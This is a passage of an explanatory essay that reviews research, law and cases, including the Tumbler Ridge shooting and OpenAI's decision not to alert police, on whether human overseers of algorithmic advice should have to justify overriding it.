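People who want overseers to give reasons usually hope this will improve decisions as well as record them. They expect an official who knows he will have to explain himself to open the file, check the score against the evidence and decide more carefully. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1980s, mostly without algorithms, and have found that having to explain a decision improves it under some conditions but makes no difference or makes it worse under others.

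### What psychologists expect

*Accountability as a Debiasing Strategy*, a law article about hiring committees, gives psychologists' usual definition of accountability as an expectation, stated or unstated, that one may have to justify one's beliefs, feelings and actions to others. Because this definition depends on what the decision-maker expects, an official can feel accountable even if no manager will ever question him, or feel unaccountable the day before an audit.

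Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that most kinds of accountability do not improve thinking. People think hardest and most self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how the person reached the decision than about how it turned out.

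People who know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it, and people who have already committed to a view tend to defend it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger showed both effects in 1989 by asking students for their thoughts on controversial political questions. Students who expected to justify themselves to a liberal or a conservative shifted their stated opinions towards that person's. Students who did not know the listener's politics considered more sides of the question, but only if they had not yet stated an opinion. If they had already stated one, they mostly thought up arguments for it.

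A benefits officer who overrides a score and then types an explanation meets few of these conditions. He writes it after he has decided, and he can guess his manager's view, since the office presumably bought the software for staff to use. If his manager reads explanations only after a payment has gone to a fraudster, she is also judging him by the result. The theory predicts that he will either follow the score to match his manager's view, or override it and write a defence. He would have more reason to think carefully if he knew beforehand that an experienced colleague would pick a few of his files at random, whether or not he had agreed with the score, and ask how he had worked through them.

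Professionals also adjust to their audience. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies evaluated an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information.

Thinking harder can make a judgement worse. In another experiment from 1989, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict students' grades from a useful fact, such as how long a student studied each week, and sometimes added facts that had nothing to do with grades. The irrelevant facts made people rely less on the useful one. This effect was stronger when people expected to justify their predictions, apparently because they tried to take everything into account. A conscientious officer might likewise give a good fraud score too little weight by trying to account for all the less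 useful facts in the file.

In some tasks, having to justify a judgement has little effect. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* reports two experiments in which people had to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. They were no more accurate on those trials and approached the task in the same way, but they felt less confident.

### Accountability in the cockpit

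The best-known tests of accountability with automated advice come from aviation. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied why people make errors by following automated systems. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the basic experiment, which did not yet involve accountability. Eighty students completed a simple flight simulation on a computer, using a joystick to stay on course while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map never did.

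The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times. All but one student followed at least one of these instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

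These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when it was right 94% of the time. They relied on it because that was easier than watching everything themselves, and they did better overall with it. They responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid. An employer that looked only at total performance would have been pleased with the aid, even though it made people far worse at catching the problems it missed.

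In a later experiment with the same kind of task (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to account for their performance. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the aid against the instruments more often and made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for speed or for staying on course did not have this benefit.

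These students knew in advance that they would have to answer for the thing the researchers wanted to improve. Many offices hold people accountable for something else. If a manager reviews how many files an officer closes in a week, the officer is accountable for speed, and having to justify overrides on a form will compete with that.

The result only partly held for professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator with modern automated displays, and again made some of them accountable. This had no significant effect on how well they flew. But whichever group they were in, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

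The link between feeling accountable and checking the instruments is only a correlation, found by going back through the data after the experiment, so it doesn't show that employers need only make people feel accountable. A pilot's temperament or training may lead her to do both. With about 25 pilots, the study could also have missed a modest effect of the experimental instruction. However, the instruction may have added little to the accountability the pilots already felt, since airline pilots are licensed, recorded and observed by colleagues.

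The same group also put two people in the simulated cockpit and found that pairs were as prone to automation bias as individuals. Teaching participants about automation bias and encouraging them to verify the system helped more than only prompting them to verify it.

### Recruiters, doctors and managers

More recent experiments have used the kind of AI advice that offices and hospitals buy. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, nine tenths of them full-time students, to act as personnel managers. For each of two jobs, participants picked the best five of ten applicants using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers had planted three mistakes in each set of ratings. Two applicants had high ratings although they lacked an essential qualification, and one had a low rating because the software had not recognised an academic title. Participants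 could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

A third of the participants read only a basic description of the dashboard. Another third also read that such systems make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. The rest read that the GDPR required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

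| Result for the first job | Basic description | Warned of errors | Told they were responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, on average | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, out of five | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |

The warning about errors led people to look at more pages. The instruction about responsibility did not significantly change how much people checked, according to the software's record of their clicks, and neither instruction significantly improved their choices. Yet people given the responsibility instruction agreed more strongly that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they felt responsible for the decision. A company that relied on its recruiters' own descriptions of how they worked would have concluded that the instruction was a success.

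The experiment cannot rule out a useful effect. The estimated effect on pages opened ranges from about four fewer than the basic group to eight more, and the task was so easy that everyone averaged more than four correct choices out of five. Laboratory participants also tend to assume that someone will evaluate them, so even the basic group may have felt accountable. But in *The application of AI in digital HRM* (Malin, Fleiß and colleagues, 2024), a related hiring experiment by an overlapping team, stressing responsibility did not change the relationship between how widely people searched the applicants and how well they chose.

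The timing of a reminder about responsibility may matter more than its content. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 licensed physicians in China ten written cases. For each case, the doctors made a diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's, and could revise their own if the two differed. The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to four groups of 24. A control group read nothing about responsibility, a second group read that doctors bore all of it, and a third read that they shared it equally. The fourth group was reminded of responsibility when their diagnosis conflicted with the AI's.

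Doctors who bore full responsibility on paper were right in 59.6% of cases, and the control group in 59.2%. Those who shared responsibility were right in 49.6%, a drop that could be due to chance, and their confidence matched their accuracy much less closely. The doctors who received the reminder were right in 71.7%.

A 12.5-point gain from a few words on a screen would be remarkable, but there are reasons to wait for a second study. With 24 doctors per group, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 21 points. Liu and Wu recorded their plans before collecting data, but entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. It is also unclear why the reminder worked. Doctors who saw it changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so some may have just adopted the AI's answer. But the doctors who shared responsibility also changed their diagnoses more often,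 and they did no better.

The reminder also could only improve how doctors handled disagreements with the AI. When the two diagnoses matched, the doctor went straight to the next case, so a mistake that both had made was not reviewed. Nobody in the study had to explain a diagnosis to a colleague or a patient. The statements allocated responsibility between doctors and the AI's developers, which is closer to telling people who will be liable than to making them explain their decisions.

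How an employer describes its software may also affect whether people feel answerable for the result. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, reports an experiment in which 1,261 human-resources and finance managers reviewed documents containing errors. Some read that an AI tool had produced the drafts, others that an "AI employee" had. Across all the managers, the wording made no significant difference. But among the 23% whose organisations already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, those who read "AI employee" placed about 9 percentage points less of the accountability on themselves, caught 16% fewer errors and more often asked for somebody else to review the work.

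As with the pilots, people who felt less answerable also checked less. But subgroup results like this often fail to replicate, especially when there is no overall effect. Organisations that put software on a staff chart also differ from others in many ways, and the label could have changed the checking and the sense of accountability separately.

One difficulty in all this work is that "accountability" bundles several things together. Dharanikota and Ilango (2026), in *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, have registered a pair of experiments, due to run until late 2027, that try to take the bundle apart. About 400 people in each will forecast demand for products, see an AI forecast and revise their own. The researchers measure reliance as

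weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) / (AI forecast − initial forecast)

so that someone who ignores the AI scores 0 and someone who adopts its forecast scores 1. In the second experiment they vary separately who takes the blame for errors, whether anyone monitors performance, and whether participants can challenge the AI's output. A heavier weight is not in itself better or worse, so they will also measure how accurate the forecasts are.

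### Does accountability reduce prejudice?

An overseer may accept an algorithm's advice when it fits a stereotype and doubt it otherwise, which researchers call selective adherence. An override rate would not reveal this, even if it were calculated separately for each group.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe experiments in the Netherlands in which people judged teachers' performance, given a prediction that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Participants deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. But in a study of 904 people, participants followed the prediction more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from software or from a person.

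The researchers then repeated the study with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and found no such pattern. In that scandal, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, public accountability changed how they treated an algorithm's advice, though only after great harm to those families. But civil servants may also differ from the general public in training or outlook, and they may have guessed what a study about ethnicity and algorithms was looking for.

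A more deliberate test needs random assignment. Busuioc and Alon-Barkat proposed one in a conference abstract, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, which reports no results. They planned to repeat their earlier experiment and tell a random group of participants, before they made their decisions, that they would be accountable. The timing follows Lerner and Tetlock's advice.

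The most discouraging evidence comes from a study that did not involve an algorithm. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) covers 3,266 managers who rated 17,149 employees at one company. The researchers found no evidence that making managers accountable narrowed the gap between the ratings of white and minority employees. They doubt that the result is explained by too small a sample or by managers overlooking the message. In an online experiment, similar wording did change people's decisions.

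That last finding matters for nearly every experiment with AI advice described here, because the participants were making pretend decisions. Someone who spends half an hour on imaginary applicants can easily take an instruction seriously. A manager with a dozen real reviews to finish may take it less seriously, because she already has opinions about her staff and has probably learned which of the company's messages have consequences.

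An older study, Castilla's *Accounting for the Gap*, points the other way. It followed almost 9,000 employees of a large company where women, ethnic minorities and people born abroad had received smaller rewards than white American men with the same evaluation scores in the same jobs. The gap shrank after senior management introduced procedures to make pay decisions more accountable and transparent. The study had no comparison group, and the two reforms arrived together, so it can't show how much either one contributed. The results at the two companies may differ because of what followed the announcement, since new procedures can give somebody the task of reviewing decisions, while a message only tells managers that somebody might review them.

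The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) discussed whether more accountability would improve the work of American intelligence agencies. It called accountability "no panacea" and recommended controlled field trials of any reform. That advice still seems right for overseers of algorithms, since there is hardly any field evidence about them.

### What doctors enter when they dismiss an alert

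Hospitals have unintentionally run the largest test of requiring people to give reasons for overrides. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's record and warns of problems such as an allergy or a clash with another medicine. Many systems let the doctor dismiss the warning but ask for a reason. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules instead of making statistical predictions, but as with Kentucky's judges, a reason is required only for overriding the software.

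*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two hospitals in Riyadh. Between June 2015 and December 2017, the software produced 4.4 million alerts, and doctors overrode 95% of them, or roughly 4,500 a day. For each override, they had to choose a reason from a menu, and then a box appeared for further explanation.

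The most common choice, at 43%, was "physician approved override", which gives no reason for the override. The next, at 38%, was "no overridden reason selected", which the hospital had included in its list of reasons. Doctors typed an entry of their own in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a row of Cs or a string of random letters.

Two clinical pharmacists reviewed the patients' records for a sample of 307 overrides and judged 79% of them appropriate, although the log alone would make the doctors look reckless. The sample took similar numbers from most types of alert, including rare ones. Weighting the results by how common each type was would raise the figure to about 87%, but this is a rough estimate because most types had fewer than 40 cases. Four fifths of all the alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and many of those were pointless. For example,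 a doctor who made up a nine-milligram dose of warfarin from tablets of different strengths could set off several.

The serious mistakes were overrides of allergy warnings. The pharmacists approved of only 43% of the overrides for newly recorded drug allergies and 62% of those for other drug allergies. No one would have found these cases from the stated reasons. The pharmacists found them because they knew the subject and could read the patients' notes.

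More informative menus produce reasons that look better. Slight and colleagues studied 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings in American primary care (*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*). Doctors most often said they would "monitor as recommended" (44%). Others said they would adjust the dose, or that the patient had already tolerated the combination. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of one large hospital, found that the same three reasons were the most common.

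These are proper medical reasons that can be checked, and Slight and colleagues checked them. In 121 of the overrides they considered appropriate, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, and the records showed that monitoring took place in 43 (36%). Some doctors also said that a patient had tolerated the drugs together when nothing in the records confirmed it. The reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides inappropriate, with risks that included sharp falls in blood pressure and damage to the heart.

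Some of the doctors who promised to monitor patients probably meant it and forgot, or left it to a colleague who didn't know. Others may have picked the phrase because it was first on the list or sounded responsible. Either way, a hospital can follow up on a promise to monitor, for instance by scheduling the blood test when the doctor selects that reason, but "Physician approved override" leaves it with nothing to follow up on.

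The quality of the decisions varies even more than the quality of the reasons. In the studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), experts considered anywhere from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate. Requiring doctors to pick a reason has evidently not brought hospitals to a common standard. It has not discouraged overrides much either, since a doctor can meet the requirement with a click or two. For inpatients in Riyadh, the software raised more than three warnings for each drug ordered, which can cause the same fatigue as an AI agent's constant requests for approval.

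### Reasons that people believe

People can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their decision. This is a harder problem for reviewers than a doctor who knowingly types "CCCC" instead of a reason.

In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings on a table. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the researchers suggested it.

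In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then secretly handed over the other photograph and asked people to explain their choice. People noticed the switch only about a quarter of the time. When they didn't notice, they often explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

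An official's reasons may not be as flimsy as this, because a manager can check them against the file, whereas choosing between two faces is a matter of taste. The findings are more worrying when the official agrees with a score. If he sees "high risk of fraud" before he opens the file, he will tend to notice the odd address and the missing payslip, and can honestly cite both as his reasons for refusing. He may have no way of knowing that he would have dismissed them if the score had been low.

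Professional training does not remove the problem. In a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots responded to a false fire warning by shutting down a working engine. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had never displayed. An investigator with only their statements would have heard experienced pilots say they had checked the warning before acting on it.

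## Who is blamed when a decision goes wrong?

People usually ask an overseer for reasons after something has visibly gone wrong. Many bad decisions are never questioned, because nobody finds out that they were bad.

### Errors that nobody sees

A bail judge, for example, might receive a recommendation to release or detain a defendant. We can assume that release is the right recommendation if the defendant would come to court and stay out of trouble, and that detention is right otherwise. The judge can follow or override a right or a wrong recommendation, so there are four possible outcomes.

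| | Who sees the error | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows a wrong recommendation** | Everyone, if she released a man who then commits a crime. Nobody, if she detained a harmless one. | The victim or the defendant. The judge can point to the algorithm. |
| **She follows a right one** | There is no error. | Nobody |
| **She overrides a right one** | Everyone, if she released a man who then commits a crime, and the file shows that she had a warning. Nobody, if she detained a harmless one. | The victim and the judge's reputation in the first case, the defendant alone in the second. |
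| **She overrides a wrong one** | There is no error in the decision, and hardly anyone learns that she corrected the algorithm's. | Nobody, though she may have had to write an explanation. |

Needless detention stays hidden because a jailed defendant has no chance to show that he would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues' estimates imply that about six in seven defendants in the city they studied would have stayed out of trouble if judges had released everyone. Many of the defendants in its jail must therefore have been held needlessly, though no one could identify them.

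Detaining a defendant can itself create evidence that seems to justify the detention. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) studied cases in Philadelphia and Miami where detention depended on which judge was on duty. Release before trial made a conviction 14 percentage points less likely, mainly because fewer defendants pleaded guilty. A detained defendant who pleads guilty to get home sooner has a conviction on file, and anyone who reads the file later will think the judge was right to detain him.

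Different errors stay hidden in other fields. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning of cancer will probably hear about it when the tumour grows, but a patient who has a needless biopsy is usually too relieved by the result to complain. When a benefits officer wrongly refuses a claim, the claimant knows at once, but she may have only her own account to challenge a refusal that matches the algorithm's score.

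Correct overrides are nearly as hard to detect as needless detentions. The hotline workers in Allegheny County who rightly overrode faulty scores got no credit until researchers recalculated the scores.

### The moral crumple zone

When an error does become visible, people may blame the wrong person for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title's term for cases in which people hold someone responsible for what an automated system did, even though that person had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal force of a failure, but that this protects the technology at the expense of its nearest operator.

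One of her cases is an override. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut itself down as designed, and backup systems started. But a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out through it. Someone had also left the valves that should have let backup water in shut after a test two days earlier.

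The operators faced a mass of alarms and thought there was too much water in the system. They switched off the remaining pumps, which the safety system had correctly started. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but objects that this account leaves out the people who had shaped their choices. The designers had provided no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known about clogging at the plant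 for weeks but kept the reactor running, and they had told staff to take shortcuts when testing valves.

The operators had the power to override the system but lacked the information they needed to use that power well. The power also made them easy to blame. A journalist said in a later documentary that the plant would have saved itself if the operators had left the pumps alone.

Elish chose a few famous accidents and relied heavily on press coverage, so she can show how such blame forms but not how common it is. She also gives a counterexample, in which the press blamed the computer. In the 1980s a software fault in the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while showing technicians an error message that implied no dose had been delivered. Elish points out that the story broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had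 already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and that the technicians could have noticed it only from patients' reports of pain. She expects crumple zones to form mainly in the first days after a well-publicised accident, when the operator is the most visible person involved and nobody has examined the design.

### How the arrangement affects who gets the blame

Chiodo and colleagues apply this idea to their three kinds of human-in-the-loop arrangement. Their example of trivial monitoring, in which the person can do little except stop the machine, is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, because Uber had not programmed it to expect people crossing away from a junction. The software warned the safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes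 to react. Uber had also disabled the automatic braking that came with the car.

The driver of Uber's self-driving car had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash, allegedly at a video on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation, while prosecutors had decided years earlier not to charge Uber. The company settled with the victim's family within two weeks of the crash, so Chiodo and colleagues overstate the driver's civil liability when they write that both criminal and civil liability fell on her. She is a poor example of a blameless operator, because an attentive driver would probably have seen the pedestrian without any warning from the car. But Uber had given her alone the job of watching a car that almost never needed her to intervene, and people are bad at that kind of monitoring.

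In trivial monitoring and in endpoint actions, such as the benefits officer's, the person's contribution is fairly easy to trace. Someone decided to use the system, and someone decided whether to accept its output. Courts may find it natural to hold the second person liable, because she made the last decision. Chiodo and colleagues think this is often unfair, since she may have had only an unexplained result to judge by.

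Responsibility is hardest to assign when a person and a machine work back and forth. For these arrangements, Chiodo and colleagues look to English litigation about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers exposed by several employers could not prove whose fibres had made them ill, and in 2006 the House of Lords made each negligent employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused.

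Sharing liability like this would stop a company from leaving all of it with its employee. But Parliament reversed the 2006 ruling for mesothelioma within months and made every negligent employer liable for the whole sum, because victims lost part of their compensation whenever a former employer had gone out of business. People harmed by software would also lose compensation if a court assigned 40% of the damages to a clerk with no savings. It might be better to copy Parliament's rule by making the deployer liable for everything and letting it dispute the supplier's share afterwards.

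### "The computer recommended it"

Some writers worry more that nobody will take the blame. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "blaming the computer" among four barriers to accountability, along with software bugs, the number of people involved and companies that own software without being liable for it. If the benefits officer wrongly refuses a claimant, he can truthfully say that he followed the score, his manager can truthfully say that the officer had the final decision, and the supplier can truthfully say that it sold the department only a prediction. Chiodo and colleagues describe the same danger at the design stage, where users rely on the system to be right and its builders rely on users to catch its mistakes.

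This excuse and the moral crumple zone can exist in the same office because they apply to different decisions. Overseers can use the excuse only when they agreed with the software. If other people accept it, they should blame an overseer less for following bad advice than for rejecting good advice. Two groups of researchers have tested whether ordinary Americans, who might serve on juries, judge doctors this way.

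In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 adults one of four stories in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI recommended standard treatment, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable if he accepted the advice. When it recommended non-standard treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly protect him, even though he then gave the patient standard care.

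A plausible explanation is that participants cared about both ordinary practice and the AI's advice. A doctor who rejected advice to give standard treatment went against both. A doctor who rejected advice to give unusual treatment followed ordinary practice but went against the AI's advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The result suggests that doctors are not always safe from blame when they do what their colleagues do.

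Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) studied a more common situation in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Their 1,334 participants read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682) on a scan. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about an AI system that had also examined the scan, then asked whether the radiologist had failed in his duty to the patient.

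| What participants learned | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found nothing, and only 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

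The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Compared with using no AI, missing something the AI had flagged reduced support for him by about 17 percentage points in the first case and 13 in the second. Agreement from the AI helped him much less than disagreement hurt him, and the differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. The AI's agreement is therefore a weak excuse, at least for a radiologist, unless he can also show that the AI is rarely wrong.

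In the brain-bleed case, participants no longer held the ignored flag against the overseer once they knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In the cancer case, the same information changed few people's judgments, perhaps because a missed cancer seems less forgivable when a person or an AI has pointed it out.

These participants read a short story alone and online. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade each other, any of which could shrink the differences. Neither experiment varied whether the doctor had written down a reason for disagreeing. Still, a radiologist who has heard about the results has a motive to order another test whenever the software flags a patient. If half of the flags are false, half of the flagged patients will have an unnecessary test, and those patients are unlikely to sue.

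### The law on disregarding advice

The law treats overrides less harshly than these participants did. In most countries no general rule obliges a doctor to follow an AI system, and ignoring one isn't in itself negligent. The patient must prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. In England, under *Bolam* (1957), doctors meet the standard if a responsible body of medical opinion would support what they did, and *Bolitho* (1997) adds that this opinion must stand up to logical analysis. A radiologist who dismissed an AI system's flag for reasons that other competent radiologists share has a good defence even if the flag was right.

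*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) concludes that under American law, a doctor who gives standard care is generally not liable, whatever the software recommended, while one who follows the software away from standard care and harms the patient may be liable. Doctors therefore face the least legal risk when they use medical AI to confirm what they already planned to do. This gives them little reason to accept advice that is unusual but right, which is the most valuable kind.

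The standard of care can change. If most hospitals come to rely on a tool that spots brain bleeds, ignoring its result without checking the scan again may become negligent. An American court can even decide that a whole profession has been too slow to adopt new technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, though few tugs carried them at the time.

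Professional guidance is developing faster than case law. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised in 2024 that doctors should be ready to explain why they followed an AI system's advice and should document their reasons for departing from it. The guidance has no direct legal force, but a lawyer could use it to ask why a doctor recorded no reason for dismissing an AI system's alert.

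American judges are immune from lawsuits over their judicial decisions, so neither a crime victim nor a needlessly detained defendant can sue a judge for overriding a bail recommendation. By contrast, as Elish notes, US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld this even though software now does much of the flying.

The person at fault often doesn't pay compensation, because employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work. In England, NHS hospitals pay for their doctors' mistakes. Claims against software makers should also become easier in the EU, where a revised directive on defective products explicitly includes software. It is due to cover products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive will help patients injured by a wrong output, but not those whose doctor overrode a correct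 one, because the software then had no defect. It also doesn't cover a lost benefit payment.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In a recent case, a company decided for itself what to do about a warning. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. AP's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reports that the company had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but did not.

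O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the sequence of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then had to decide whether it had broken the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI's threshold for referral was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company says it saw no credible and imminent planning.

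OpenAI did act on the flag, accepting that the account broke its rules and closing it. The disputed decision was whether to call the police. O'Leary's letter describes that as a question for people and does not mention a recommendation from the software.

Reports differ on who at OpenAI decided not to contact the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the question and management decided against it. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert* (2026), which also draws on the *Journal*, reports that the staff made the decision themselves. Survivors allege in lawsuits that the company's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the RCMP, but the public relations team overruled them (Bond,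 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claims about that team's leader false. He said that the investigators report to him and that public relations played no part.

Who is to blame depends on which version of events is true. If the reviewers applied the threshold correctly, the fault lay mainly in the threshold, and blaming them would shield whoever wrote it. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria, which no longer require a user to have discussed a target, means and timing, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account under the new rules. If executives overruled trained investigators, the executives are responsible.

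OpenAI had no clear legal duty to report the account. Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, contrasts the company with banks, which must report suspected money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report some dangerous patients. Without such a duty, OpenAI also didn't have to explain to a regulator why it hadn't reported the account. The lawsuits may establish a duty. Since *Tarasoff* (1976), therapists in California, where the victims sued, have had to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten, but a chatbot company is not a therapist and has hundreds of millions of users.

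Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa within two weeks of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. Seven victims' families sued that month, and another thirty complaints followed in September. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that the province had also sued.

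The federal government introduced an online safety bill in June. It would require chatbot services to take emergency measures in a crisis and, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*, to be open about their thresholds for reporting. According to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*, a new regulator could also issue guidance on when to contact the police. The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes the minister still defending it before a parliamentary committee around the end of November.

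### Disasters and ordinary cases

Because eight people died, OpenAI's executives have had to explain themselves to ministers, journalists and lawyers, who are forums in Bovens's terms. If the company had decided in June 2025 not to report a user who then did nothing, that decision would have looked the same at the time, but nobody outside the company would have asked about it.

It is also hard to judge a decision fairly after a disaster. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked anaesthetists to assess anaesthetic care in a series of cases, and gave different reviewers the same case with different outcomes. When the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Anyone reading Van Rootselaar's messages today knows what she did eight months later, but the original reviewers did not.

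Ordinary accountability would cover decisions regardless of how they turned out. Canada's AI minister moved some way towards this in March, when he wanted OpenAI to reassess whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the RCMP (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). That would test the referral threshold on cases whose outcomes were not yet known, but it would still look for only one kind of error, the failure to report people the company should have reported.

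The opposite error is a needless report to the police, which resembles a needless detention. A teenager writing a violent short story might find armed police at her door, and if they leave without finding anything, the company may never learn that it was wrong. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that AI companies should be more open about how they handle such cases instead of referring more of them. A company that expects lawsuits only over users it fails to report will tend to report too many, so anyone reviewing its decisions would also need to look at the referrals where police found nothing.

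## Should an overseer have to justify ignoring an algorithm?

Blame makes overseers explain the decisions that end in disaster. A duty to give reasons would make them explain ordinary decisions as well, including wrong ones that nobody would otherwise notice. The usual argument for such a duty has three premises:

1. People with power over others must answer for how they use it.
2. Answering for a decision means giving reasons for it.
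3. An override without reasons can hide bias and error.

If all this is true, an overseer who ignores an algorithm owes somebody an explanation.

### Power over other people

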